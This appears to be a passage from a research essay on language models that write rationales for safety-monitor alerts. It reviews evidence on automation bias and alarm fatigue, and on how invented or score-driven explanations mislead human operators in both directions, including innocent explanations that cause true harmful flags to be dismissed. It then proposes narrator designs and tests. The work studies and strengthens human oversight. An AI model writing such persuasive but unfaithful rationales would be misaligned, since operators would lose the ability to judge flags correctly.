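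On this account, an explanation of the chemistry teacher's alert is better when it quotes the conversation than when it makes claims about the monitor. An operator without access to the probe can judge claims about it only by whether they sound reasonable, and a narrator's false claims usually sound reasonable.

Checking quotations is also one-sided, as in the maze. A single line can give an operator a good reason to investigate but can't show that a long conversation is harmless, so a rationale that recommends dismissal is harder to verify than one that recommends action.

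Fok and Weld argue that faithfulness matters much less than checkability for a single decision. A person can safely use an unfaithful explanation if it points to evidence that settles the question. This applies to the facts a narrator quotes from the conversation when explaining an alert.

Faithfulness matters more when the monitor's own reason is bad. Fok and Weld accept that an explanation can expose a fatal flaw, for example if a system that diagnoses lung cancer from scans highlights something outside the lung. An operator who learned of a similar flaw in a safety monitor would still have to read the conversation, which might be harmful for another reason. But more than 99 per cent of the flags in the earlier example are false, so reasons to discount a flag could be the most useful part of a rationale.

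## Automation bias in work with alerts

The participants in these experiments judged a few dozen items at most. A security analyst or content reviewer may see hundreds of alerts in a shift, nearly all of them false, and rarely learns whether a closed alert was real. People in these jobs have good reason to distrust alerts but little time to check them.

### Wrongful action and missed harm

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation instead of checking for oneself. It causes errors of commission, such as when an operator suspends the chemistry teacher's account because of a false alert, and errors of omission, such as when an operator overlooks a real weapons request because no monitor flagged it.

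Much of the early research concerned aircraft cockpits. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flight task, with or without a computer aid. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it missed the event more often than students who had only the instruments. Many also followed the aid's wrong advice, even though reliable instruments contradicted it.

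Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They found both kinds of error among experts and beginners, and concluded that training and instructions do not reliably prevent them. In their account, people with several tasks shift their attention away from whatever the automation seems to be handling.

Meyer distinguished two ways of trusting a warning system. Compliance means acting when the system raises an alarm, and reliance on silence means carrying on as normal when it doesn't. The two can change separately. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found that events the system missed mainly weakened people's reliance on silence, whereas false alarms weakened both.

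A narrator that writes only about flags mostly affects compliance. Its text can lead an operator to act on a false alert or to close a true one. In the second case, the operator overrules the monitor because they trust the narrator, so distrusting one automated system does not protect against automation bias. Summaries of unflagged traffic, like those in Anthropic's hierarchical system, affect reliance on the absence of alerts. An operator who reads that a user mostly asks for help with homework will probably not search for the one conversation that the summary left out.

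### What false alarms teach

In a security operations centre, analysts watch an organisation's computers and networks for attacks. According to figures cited in *Too Much to Trust* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025), an average centre receives 3,832 alerts a day, and analysts ignore 62 per cent of them. Researchers call the underlying problem alarm fatigue. People who hear too many alarms respond to fewer of them, and more slowly.

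This response is partly sensible. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found that most people in their experiment responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. But matching the rate works badly when true alarms are very rare. In the earlier example, 80 of 10,079 flags were correct, or about 0.8 per cent. An operator who investigated 0.8 per cent of the flags at random would open 80 cases and expect to find less than one harmful conversation. To do better, the operator needs a way to tell correct flags from false ones, which a rationale appears to provide.

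A persuasive rationale can undo the caution an operator has learned from experience. After 50 false alarms about chemistry homework, an operator who sees only a score of 0.93 from the weapons probe will expect another false alarm. If the narrator adds "consistent with stockpiling precursors", the fifty-first alert looks like an exception, even if the narrator could have written the same about the other 50.

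A rationale can also lead an operator to dismiss a true flag. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, interviewed security analysts who attributed most of their false alarms to benign triggers, in which the alarm correctly detects behaviour that has a legitimate explanation. Analysts therefore spend much of their time looking for innocent explanations, and a narrator can supply one immediately.

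Suppose a narrator gives an innocent explanation for 95 per cent of the false flags in the example and for 20 per cent of the correct ones. An operator who closes every alert with such an explanation, without reading the conversation, removes about 9,500 false alarms and raises the precision of the remaining alerts from 0.8 per cent to about 11 per cent. But the operator also closes 16 of the 80 harmful cases. Only about one in 600 closures is wrong, so an operator who checked a hundred of them would probably find no mistakes and would have good reason to stop checking.

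### Explanations in security operations centres

Rastogi and colleagues surveyed 248 security analysts and interviewed 24 about explanations of AI alerts. The analysts were willing to accept output from a less accurate system if its explanations seemed relevant and cited evidence. During triage, the first quick sorting of alerts, they skipped long explanations and looked for the main indicators and the next step. One analyst wanted to know how the system had arrived at a percentage. A narrator without access to the monitor cannot truthfully answer that question.

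Rastogi and colleagues drew a curve from their interviews in which trust rises with a moderate amount of explanation and falls when there is too much. The curve summarises what analysts said about their trust and does not measure their decisions. The researchers also describe a pilot test of explanations adapted to an analyst's role. Average triage time fell from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes, and analysts' trust matched the model's confidence 82 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for basic explanations. They give no sample size. Matching the model's confidence is also a doubtful goal, because an overconfident model would then make analysts overconfident.

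The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes how opaque systems lead analysts to trust them too much or too little, and presents language models as a natural way to put feature attributions into words. Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, tested how such text compares with other formats. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four in each format:

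| Shown with the AI's recommendation | Accuracy | Time per alert | Workload (0 to 100) | Trust (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65 per cent | 18.4 seconds | 37.5 | 54.2 |
| Written rationale of two or three sentences | 71 per cent | 16.7 seconds | 42.1 | 62.7 |
| What would have changed the recommendation | 78 per cent | 21.2 seconds | 58.3 | 71.4 |
| Confidence display, with a rationale on request | 82 per cent | 19.1 seconds | 49.6 | 77.9 |

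People decided fastest with a written rationale alone, but less accurately than with either of the last two formats. Rajhans reports that novices read the rationales quickly, sometimes accepted them uncritically and tended to trust them too much. Rajhans still recommends written rationales as the main format for junior analysts.

Each accuracy figure comes from only 96 decisions. No participant worked without an explanation, and Rajhans does not report results separately for alerts on which the AI was wrong, so the study cannot show how much over-reliance the rationales caused. The trust scale measures how much people trusted the system, not whether it deserved their trust.

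Analysts who can choose how to use a language model seem to ask it for help with their work rather than for verdicts. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) studied 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 over ten months. Most queries asked the model to interpret technical data, such as an unfamiliar command, or to improve a piece of writing. The analysts made the decisions about threats themselves.

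This result is encouraging, but the setting made it likely. The analysts had volunteered, a few of them sent a large share of the queries, and GPT-4 knew little about any particular case because it had no access to the company's systems. The analysts also had to decide to ask GPT-4, whereas a narrator's text arrives with the alert, before the operator has formed a question, and usually contains a judgment. Singh and colleagues recommend that investigation assistants show evidence in preference to recommendations.

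### The work of checking an explanation

An explanation saves time only if reading and checking it takes less time than examining the case. Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* with 18 security analysts at Google and 50 real incidents. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model from 2024, received the full record of each investigation and wrote a summary. Analysts who had read the record then compared it with the summary a colleague had written at the time.

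Analysts preferred the human summary to the model's in 128 of 211 comparisons (61 per cent). They found that the model had left out important details in 35 per cent of comparisons, but the human summaries had omissions too, since analysts judged the model's summary more complete in 41 per cent. The summaries differed in accuracy, with analysts finding factual errors in the model's summary in 42 per cent of comparisons and criticising the facts in the human summary in only 4 per cent.

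Several of the errors would matter in an alert. One summary included a claim, without support in the record, that a project's owner was working to improve security. Another overstated how critical a computer was. One analyst mistook a human-written summary for the model's and complained of its "hallucinations", so people suspicious of AI text can misdirect that suspicion at human writing.

The model's summaries were more useful as first drafts. Analysts corrected 75 of them, changing a median of 27 per cent of the text. Two other analysts preferred the corrected versions to summaries written by people in 77 per cent of comparisons. Editing took an average of 250 seconds and writing from scratch took 310, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some analysts complained that checking the facts was tiring, and one said it could take longer than writing the summary.

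Newer models probably make fewer such errors. The larger difference from alert work is that these analysts had the record open and were instructed to produce a correct text. An operator has to decide about a case and is not asked to correct the rationale, so an error that an editor would have removed could go uncorrected and affect the decision.

Experts are not always enthusiastic about model-written explanations. *Beyond the Syntax* (Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which ten experts assessed rules that a language model had written for detecting network intrusions. The experts rated the explanations at about 3 out of 5 for helping them understand the rules, although the researchers had already removed the bad explanations. The experts judged only 37.5 per cent of the rules fit to use. The four with at least three years' experience were harsher, rejecting rules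 in 11 of 16 judgments.

One expert noticed that a rule detected file-sharing traffic, while its alert message described an attempt to guess passwords. Every alert from that rule would have misled the analyst about what had triggered it. The expert could find the mistake because the rule was a line of readable text, but an operator who reads a similar message about a probe has no such text to compare it with.

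*AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations*, a University at Buffalo news story drafted by AI and edited by staff, reports on 32 interviews by Raghvendra Singh, a doctoral student there. Security staff told Singh that AI had reduced the number of alerts but that they now had to interpret confidence scores, evidence and explanations for each case, a burden Singh calls "explanation load". The interviewees' trust in AI rose after visible successes and fell after failures.

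They also cared whether a decision would stand up to an auditor or a lawyer. Some organisations require formal documentation when someone overrides the AI. Agreeing is then less work than disagreeing, because the operator can cite the narrator's reasons instead of writing new ones. An operator could therefore accept a doubtful rationale without finding it convincing.

### Clinicians and content moderators

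Randomised studies of doctors give clearer evidence of harm from wrong advice, though none of the studies described here tested written explanations of risk alerts. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 clinicians descriptions of patients with breathing failure. Their accuracy was 73 per cent without AI. Deliberately biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 percentage points, and the same predictions with highlighted X-rays lowered it by 9.1. The highlighting did not significantly reduce the loss of accuracy, even though it could show that the model relied on irrelevant parts of the image.

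*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 44 physicians who had all taken a course on AI. Those who received correct recommendations from a language model scored about 85 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received recommendations with deliberate errors in half of the cases scored about 73 per cent. The course evidently did not make the physicians immune to automation bias, but the trial had no untrained group, so it could not show whether the course helped.

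*Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese et al., 2024), the most closely matched experiment on content moderators, measured how quickly professionals judged social media posts. General explanations did not change their speed, and the moderators often ignored them. Structured explanations, which linked parts of a post to parts of the policy, reduced decision time by 7.4 per cent. Experienced reviewers may therefore protect themselves from vague rationales by skipping them, but they will pay more attention to a rationale that fits how they work, whether it is right or wrong.

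### When a summary changes what people remember

Reviewers often read both a record and a summary of it. An experiment in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Sim, Eiger and Kohno, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that the record corrects the summary. The experiment used short animated videos in which a car hits a pedestrian. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), two consumer AI systems wrote 20 summaries of the videos, and 19 did not mention the collision.

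Sim and colleagues had people watch a video and later read an AI-generated summary of it that was either accurate or misleading. In a recognition test on the video, people were 84 per cent accurate after an accurate summary and 45 per cent accurate after a misleading one, according to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026). Khusainov (2026) reports in the Russian outlet Medical Insider that the effect appeared whether readers believed a person or an AI had written the summary. Labelling a summary as AI-written may therefore offer little protection.

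The gap is very large, but it has several possible explanations. The summary may have erased some people's memory of the detail. Others may never have noticed the detail and taken it from the text, or remembered it correctly but trusted the text more. Psychologists have debated these explanations since the 1980s. The distinction matters little for a reviewer's decision, because in each case the person reports something that the record contradicts.

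Unlike these participants, operators can reopen the conversation. The danger is greatest when they don't, for example when they write a case note at the end of a shift or answer an appeal weeks later. An operator who had read the teacher's questions and then the rationale might wrongly recall that the teacher asked about keeping a large supply, when the teacher actually asked how long an opened bottle lasts.

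Conversation could make the problem worse. MIT Media Lab researchers found that chatbots that slipped false details into a discussion produced more false memories than misleading text did. A warning can help. In *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event*, people endorsed less misinformation in a recognition test after being warned that reports can contain mistakes and told to rely only on their own memory.

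### Losing the option to say "I don't know"

Besides acting on an alert or closing it, an operator can usually leave the question open and pass the case to a specialist. This may be the best choice for the chemistry teacher, whose identity the operator cannot confirm. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested how AI advice affects people's willingness to leave a question open.

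In five experiments, researchers asked 3,132 people six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, and let them decline any question. Some people had access to a language model's answers. The researchers had chosen the model and the questions so that these answers were nearly always wrong. In some groups, people gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and received nothing for declining.

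| Experiment | How the AI's answer appeared | Money at stake | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | On request | No | 36 per cent | 6 per cent |
| 1b | On request | No | 44 per cent | 3 per cent |
| 2 | On request | No | 17 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 2 | On request | Yes | 21 per cent | 2 per cent |
| 3 | On request | No | 32 per cent | 2 per cent |
| 3 | On request | Yes | 41 per cent | 8 per cent |
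| 4 | Automatically | No | 35 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 4 | Automatically | Yes | 39 per cent | 7 per cent |

The last experiment most resembles a narrated alert, because the advice appeared whether or not people wanted it. Without money at stake, people answered 27 per cent of the questions correctly on their own and 7 per cent with the AI, so they must have given up some answers they would otherwise have got right. Only the second experiment measured confidence. Without money at stake, average confidence there rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 when the AI was available.

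Financial incentives helped somewhat. In the fourth experiment they doubled the share of correct answers with AI, from 7 to 14 per cent, and in the second and third they made people request advice less often. This fits an earlier finding by Skitka and colleagues that making people accountable for accuracy reduced automation bias. But the incentives did not come close to restoring people's willingness to decline. In the fourth experiment, the averages imply a loss of about 39 cents over six questions with AI and about 4 cents without it. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on declining, but found no evidence that it did.

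They argue that participants could not have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable. But the participants did not know that, and a language model is often a reasonable source for facts about films. Some of the fall in declined answers may therefore reflect a reasonable but mistaken belief. An operator who knows that 99 per cent of a monitor's flags are false starts with a different belief, and the experiments do not show how that operator would react. The experiments also used only film questions and did not test AI that was usually right.

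If the effect carries over, the error rate of the operator's decisions would not fully measure it. A narrator could sharply reduce the number of cases that reach a chemist without changing the balance between wrongful suspensions and missed harm.

### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls "automation bias", particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for a human decision.

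The Act originally applied these requirements from August 2, 2026 to its listed high-risk uses, such as certain systems in employment and law enforcement, and from August 2, 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In May 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone the first date to December 2, 2027 and the second to August 2, 2028. A monitor that looks for weapons requests in chat traffic does not obviously fall under any listed use. An insider-threat detector might fall under one, because the list includes systems that monitor and evaluate employees' behaviour.

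The evidence suggests that awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard on its own. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that instructions do not reliably prevent the bias, and the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had studied AI before it misled them. For most uses of systems that identify people remotely by features such as their faces, Article 14 also requires at least two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. A similar rule for safety alerts would add less protection than it seems to if both reviewers first read the same rationale.

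## Designing and testing a narrator

A developer can prevent many invented reasons by limiting what the narrator may write. Each limit has a drawback, usually that it takes more time or loses observations about the conversation. Researchers have tested some limits much more thoroughly than others.

### Templates and quotations

In the strictest design, software replaces the narrator and puts the monitor's name, score, threshold and measured precision into a fixed sentence, which cannot contain an invented motive or reverse the meaning of a number. Language models make both mistakes, which can be hard to spot. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) reports that one credit narrative reversed the sign of three attributions but would pass a casual review.

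To estimate precision, people have to check a sample of flags. If they confirm 8 of 1,000, the estimate is 0.8 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.4 to 1.6. The estimate becomes outdated when traffic changes, and an average over all flags may be wrong for chemistry questions.

Operators may also find bare numbers hard to use. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system that looks for money mules, people whose bank accounts criminals use to move money. Analysts found its charts of SHAP values slow to interpret. They reported forming a first hypothesis sooner after the developers added written summaries, although nobody tested this in a controlled experiment. The summaries replaced names such as "txn_credit_p7d_p180d_ratio_sum" with a plain description of a sudden rise in incoming money, though a fixed glossary could replace the names without a language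 model.

A less strict design lets a language model choose lines from the conversation, while ordinary code checks that each line appears there word for word. The best evidence for this approach comes from fact-checking. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, built an AI system that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and judged whether a sentence was accurate. It judged 87.7 per cent of 1,918 sentences correctly. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, its accuracy was 60.5 per cent, compared with 71.3 per cent for people working without it.

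The researchers therefore gave those 280 sentences to people and varied how much of the system's work they saw. People who saw only search results and quotations did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. When people also saw the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence, they relied on the AI too much. Combining the AI's confident verdicts with the judgments of people who saw only the evidence was 91.3 per cent accurate, compared with 89.3 per cent when people had no help. The benefit disappeared as people gained practice, and the more leading kinds of help became harmful. An operator who has reviewed alerts for months may therefore gain less from quotations than a new operator.

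Other work also supports the use of checkable evidence. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), explanations that cited specific evidence from a question increased appropriate switching to another answer by 12 per cent. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them took less effort than doing the task. Linking each quotation to its place in the conversation would make checking easier.

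Code can detect an invented quotation but not a misleading selection of real ones, such as one that omits the teacher's question about ventilated cabinets. Developers can reduce this risk by requiring the narrator to quote evidence against the flag as well as for it.

### Highlighted words

A monitor can also mark words in the conversation instead of writing prose. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, built a small guard with two classifiers that share an internal representation of a prompt. One labels the prompt safe or unsafe, and the other labels the words that support the verdict. The largest version has 304 million parameters.

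The training method deals directly with a language model's habit of defending whatever conclusion it receives:

1. GPT-4o-mini answers two questions about each prompt, why it is safe and why it is unsafe, and lists the words that support each answer.
2. The researchers keep the words only if the model accepts the correct assumption and disputes the false one.
3. The words that appear in both answers become the training labels.

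A developer could apply the same check to a narrator and discard its rationale if the narrator justifies the flag and the absence of a flag equally readily.

To test faithfulness, Islam and Surdeanu masked the highlighted words and ran the guard again. On one dataset, masking the top three words reduced F1 from 87.8 to 37.8, so the guard depended on them. On another, the F1 of a version trained on different data fell only from 88.0 to 77.7, so most of its verdicts stayed the same without those words. They did not report the effect of masking other words, so some of each drop could come from damaging the text.

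The guard's highlights also matched the reference labels much better than SHAP's did, with an F1 of 79.6 against 45.9 on the first dataset. But GPT-4o-mini generated those labels by the same method as the training labels. SHAP's score would fall if it highlighted a word that the classifier used but GPT-4o-mini had labeled irrelevant.

Highlights can also influence a reader without informing them. In a survey in *FraudShield* (2026), 97 per cent of people recognised a scam when the text had highlights, against 76 per cent without them. The paper reports no results for harmless texts, so the highlights may simply have made people more suspicious. If software highlighted "oxidisers" in the teacher's question, an operator could easily take the highlight as a sign of danger.

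### A reader that does not know the score

If an operator needs a summary or an opinion, the developer can get it from a model that receives the conversation and the policy but not the score. This reader model cannot adapt its account to the score, so the operator is less likely to count the flag as two pieces of evidence. Kapetanovic and colleagues' results support this design, since GPT-4.1 corrected almost twice as many of a classifier's errors when it did not see the classifier's label.

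The developer must also avoid revealing the flag indirectly, for example by describing the conversation as "escalated" in the prompt. Giving the reader model a mixture of flagged and unflagged conversations under the same prompt removes such clues. It also shows how often the model reports problems in ordinary traffic, though processing the unflagged conversations takes extra computation.

The reader's opinion can still be wrong. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) evaluated an AI agent that investigated fraud cases and could depart from a classifier's verdict. When it did, it gave coherent reasons, but these led to misplaced confidence and did not reflect better judgment. A developer should therefore measure the reader's accuracy on flagged cases before showing its opinion to operators.

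### Permission to give no reason

A narrator needs the option of writing that the reason for a flag is unknown. If it has only the text and the score, this is always the correct answer, and a template can print it. A narrator with attributions or activations also needs this option, because its evidence may be weak or contradictory.

There is indirect evidence that a middle option helps. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, models rated computer activity as low, medium or high suspicion, and the researchers counted only "high" as a reported attack. When they also counted "medium", most models did worse on almost every task, because false alarms increased while the number of real attacks found often stayed the same. The models had evidently rated many of their doubtful cases "medium".

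A narrator could overuse this option, and operators might learn to ignore it. Angdembay recommends reporting which cases receive an explanation and which do not. For a narrator, this would show whether it declined mainly on false alarms, where declining is most useful, or mainly on cases that were hard to read.

### A case for and against the flag

A narrator can argue both for and against the flag, so that the operator does not see only the reasons that support it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* tested this with hard science questions that participants mostly could not solve. About 25 people in each group judged whether an AI's answers were correct, and half of the answers were wrong. If accepting an answer corresponds to acting on a flag, the acceptance rates give d′ and c:

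| Shown with the AI's answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4 per cent | 54.2 per cent | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| A case for the answer | 74.0 per cent | 58.0 per cent | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| A case for and against | 67.7 per cent | 46.9 per cent | 0.54 | −0.19 |

The one-sided case made people more willing to accept any answer. The two-sided case barely changed that willingness, and only it reduced acceptance of wrong answers. The paper concludes that only the two-sided case really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but d′, which measures that ability, rose with both. Each group judged only about 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, so even the rise from 0.16 to 0.54 could be due to chance.

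People rated the one-sided case helpful 83.0 per cent of the time, compared with 72.4 per cent for the two-sided case. People who said they already knew the answer were right 80.0 per cent of the time with no explanation and 61.5 per cent with the two-sided case. These groups were small, but the result suggests that a manufactured objection could make an expert doubt a correct judgment.

Jain and colleagues cite earlier studies in which contrasting explanations reduced over-reliance but made people ignore good advice more often. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw an AI's two most likely answers. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had answered correctly and by 5.3 points on questions it had answered wrongly, but the smaller gain was not statistically significant. Listing an alternative may therefore help little unless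 the operator also has evidence for choosing between the two answers.

### Asking for the operator's judgment first

The software can hide the rationale until the operator has read the conversation and recorded a decision. This is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts automatic acceptance. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that such steps reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the most effective steps were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome.

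Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 participants making psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, in which three forcing steps failed to reduce bias from an AI's recommendations. The steps were least effective for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. It also cites a study in which showing people part of an AI's solution reduced their reliance on wrong answers, but showing the complete solution worked better.

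For alerts, the method also lets the developer count how often the rationale changed a right decision to a wrong one, provided the software records what the operator decided before and after reading it. But an extra 30 seconds on each of 1,000 alerts adds more than eight hours of work, so a company could reserve the step for serious actions, such as suspending the teacher's account.

### Disclaimers and marks of uncertainty

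A disclaimer is very easy to add. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) compared a disclaimer with two other changes to GPT-4o's advice. Their 400 participants answered law-school logic questions and estimated the number of beans in a jar, saw good or bad advice, and answered again. The disclaimer reminded people to verify the advice. The second change coloured the words to which GPT-4o had assigned a low probability, and the third gave the reasoning but left people to work out the answer.

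The results for the logic questions cover only cases in which the advice differed from the person's first answer:

| Version of the advice | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66 per cent | 56 per cent | 1.17 |
| With a disclaimer | 71 per cent | 44 per cent | 1.62 |
| Uncertain words coloured | 52 per cent | 38 per cent | 1.35 |
| Answer left out | 58 per cent | 37 per cent | 1.54 |

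All three changes reduced reliance on bad advice. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio (p = .04), because the other two also appeared to make people ignore more good advice. None of the changes improved the ratio for the jars. Colouring the words made people rate the advice as less accurate and less helpful. A word's probability measures how predictable the wording was, which can have little to do with whether a claim is true.

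The evidence that the disclaimer works comes from just two logic questions. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may stop noticing a fixed message after seeing it many times, and an operator would see it on every alert. Everyone in the experiment had answered before reading the advice, so the experiment did not test the disclaimer without that step.

People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had used the advice well. On the logic questions, it rose more after they had wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they had made the right choice, so a company should not rely on confidence to choose cases for a second review.

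### The teacher's alert, rewritten

An alert that combines several of these designs could read:

> The chemical weapons probe gave this conversation a score of 0.93, above its threshold of 0.90. In the last audit, reviewers confirmed 8 of 1,000 flags from this probe. The user asks which acids to keep away from which oxidisers, what needs a ventilated cabinet, and how long an opened bottle lasts. These questions are about storing reactive chemicals, which supports the flag. But keeping acids away from oxidisers is ordinary safety practice, and the user does not ask how to make or release anything. The reason for the probe's score and the user's identity are unknown.

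Code writes the first paragraph and the sentence about the probe's reason. A reader model that has not seen the score writes the rest. Each question links to the line it refers to in the conversation, and the remark about stockpiling has been removed.

The developer could add evidence about the probe by scoring altered versions of the text. With the invented figures from the earlier SHAP example, the alert could show that the score fell to 0.09 when software replaced "oxidisers" with ordinary text. This would suggest to an operator that the probe had reacted to a single common word.

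### Tests that need no human subjects

Developers often judge explanations by asking people what they think of them. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel showed 128 people charts of feature attributions with and without text by a language model (*Can AI Help Explain AI?*, 2026). The text raised their self-rated understanding by 0.35 points and their trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales. The gain was largest for people with the least experience of such charts, who are probably also the least able to notice a false explanation. They did not measure whether the text improved anyone's decisions, and a narrator whose reasons were made up might have received similar ratings.

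Time saved is not a sufficient measure of a narrator either. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* lists a tool, HuntGPT, that reduced investigation time by 37 per cent, but an operator who accepts every rationale will also be fast. A developer can run four tests of the narrator itself before any operator sees an alert.

One test changes the monitor's score but keeps the conversation the same. The developer gives the narrator the teacher's conversation once with a score of 0.93 and once with 0.04, then removes the numbers from both rationales. A judge who does not know which score each rationale came from rates how suspicious each one makes the user seem. Any consistent difference in the ratings shows how much the score shapes the narrator's account of the user. A reader model that never receives the score passes automatically.

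One test changes the monitor while keeping the text and score the same. The developer trains one probe to depend on topic and another to depend on format, confirms this by editing inputs, and then finds conversations to which both probes give nearly the same score. A judge reads the narrator's rationales and guesses which probe was running for each. With 100 rationales, random guessing would give 59 or more correct answers only about 4 per cent of the time, so a result that high is evidence that the rationales contain information about the monitor. A narrator given only the text and the score cannot pass except by luck, so the test is most useful for checking whether attributions or activations have added anything.

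A developer can test the narrator on false alarms by collecting flags that reviewers found to be wrong and counting how often it still gives a reason to suspect the user. Dividing the rate for correct flags by this rate gives a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly such a reason supports the flag. The developer can also take random harmless conversations and tell the narrator that a monitor flagged them. Since these conversations are harmless, any reason for suspicion it gives comes from being asked to explain a flag.

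The attack-investigation benchmark scored explanations only when a model had correctly identified an attack, and the average for each task was between 3.79 and 4.64 out of 5. False alarms need their own test because those scores exclude them, and they are the cases in which invented reasons matter most. On one set of harmless computer records, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged 116 of 145 segments and GPT-5 wrongly flagged 12.

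The researchers read the explanations for 19 false alarms that at least four of the five models raised, but did not score them. In 18 of the 19, the models relied heavily on suspicious names. Gemini 2.5 Pro called a scheduled task named "clear_logs" the "most damning evidence" of an attack. The researchers considered four of the 19 hard to label without more context, so a few of these suspicions may have been reasonable.

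One test of a narrator applies Mayne and colleagues' simulatability test to a separate monitor. A predictor model guesses, with and without the narrator's rationale, whether an edited conversation will pass the monitor's threshold. If the rationale attributes the alert to the teacher's question about opened bottles, the predictor should expect the score to drop most when that question is removed. In the invented SHAP figures, removing "opened bottle" lowers the score to 0.53, but removing "oxidisers" lowers it to 0.09, so the rationale would mislead the predictor.

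Mayne and colleagues warn that editing one thing at a time can miss combinations that affect a result, and that random edits can produce unrealistic text. A developer could avoid both problems by using real conversations about school laboratories, home cleaning and garden chemicals. A rationale from a model that knows nothing about the monitor is a useful comparison, because a good guess about what weapons probes usually detect will also improve predictions.

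### An experiment with operators

No published experiment appears to have tested how operators use a language model's explanation of a flag from a probe or safety classifier. The closest in design is *From Text to Trust* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which asked GPT-4 to explain the predictions of a random forest, a standard type of prediction model, without access to the random forest's workings. The random forest predicted a person's income with 76 per cent accuracy and whether a defendant would reoffend with 62 per cent accuracy. GPT-4 wrote, for example, that ten years of education made a high income less likely.

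The 134 participants in the income task and 150 in the reoffending task were split into groups that saw no explanation, all of the explanations at once, or a few one after another. The explanations did not significantly change accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance. Each group had only 40 to 61 people, so this is weak evidence that the explanations were harmless.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues had software choose which explanations to show. It estimated the best decision by combining the prediction with a model of human judgment, then showed the explanations most likely to lead a person to that decision. Accuracy rose and over-reliance fell. Because the method steers people toward the software's estimate, it helps only when that estimate is better than their own judgment.

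An experiment on safety alerts could use archived conversations with known outcomes, so that no user would be affected, and assign professional reviewers at random to four conditions:

| What the operator sees with the conversation | What the condition tests |
|---|---|
| The score alone | The starting point for comparison |
| The score and the monitor's precision | Whether an honest number is enough |
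| The score and a rationale | Whether ordinary narration helps |
| The score and a rationale written for a randomly assigned score | Whether the text changes decisions regardless of the case |

In the last condition, a coin toss decides whether the narrator receives a high or a low score, and its text must not mention the number. The operator still sees the real score. If operators act more often after reading text written for a high score, the text must be the cause, because it was assigned at random.

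The researchers would measure H, F and the time spent on each alert. If operators have only two choices, error recovery on false flags equals 1 − F. It would be more informative to measure how often operators decide correctly when the rationale supports the wrong decision, including when it gives an innocent explanation for a harmful conversation. Operators should also be able to refer a case to a specialist, since a rationale might discourage referrals.

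The experiment has to be large enough to detect a harmful effect. In the earlier example, rationales raised F from 0.30 to 0.42. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting that rise at the 5 per cent significance level, the number of independent judgments of false flags in each condition is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.42 × 0.58) / (0.42 − 0.30)² ≈ 250

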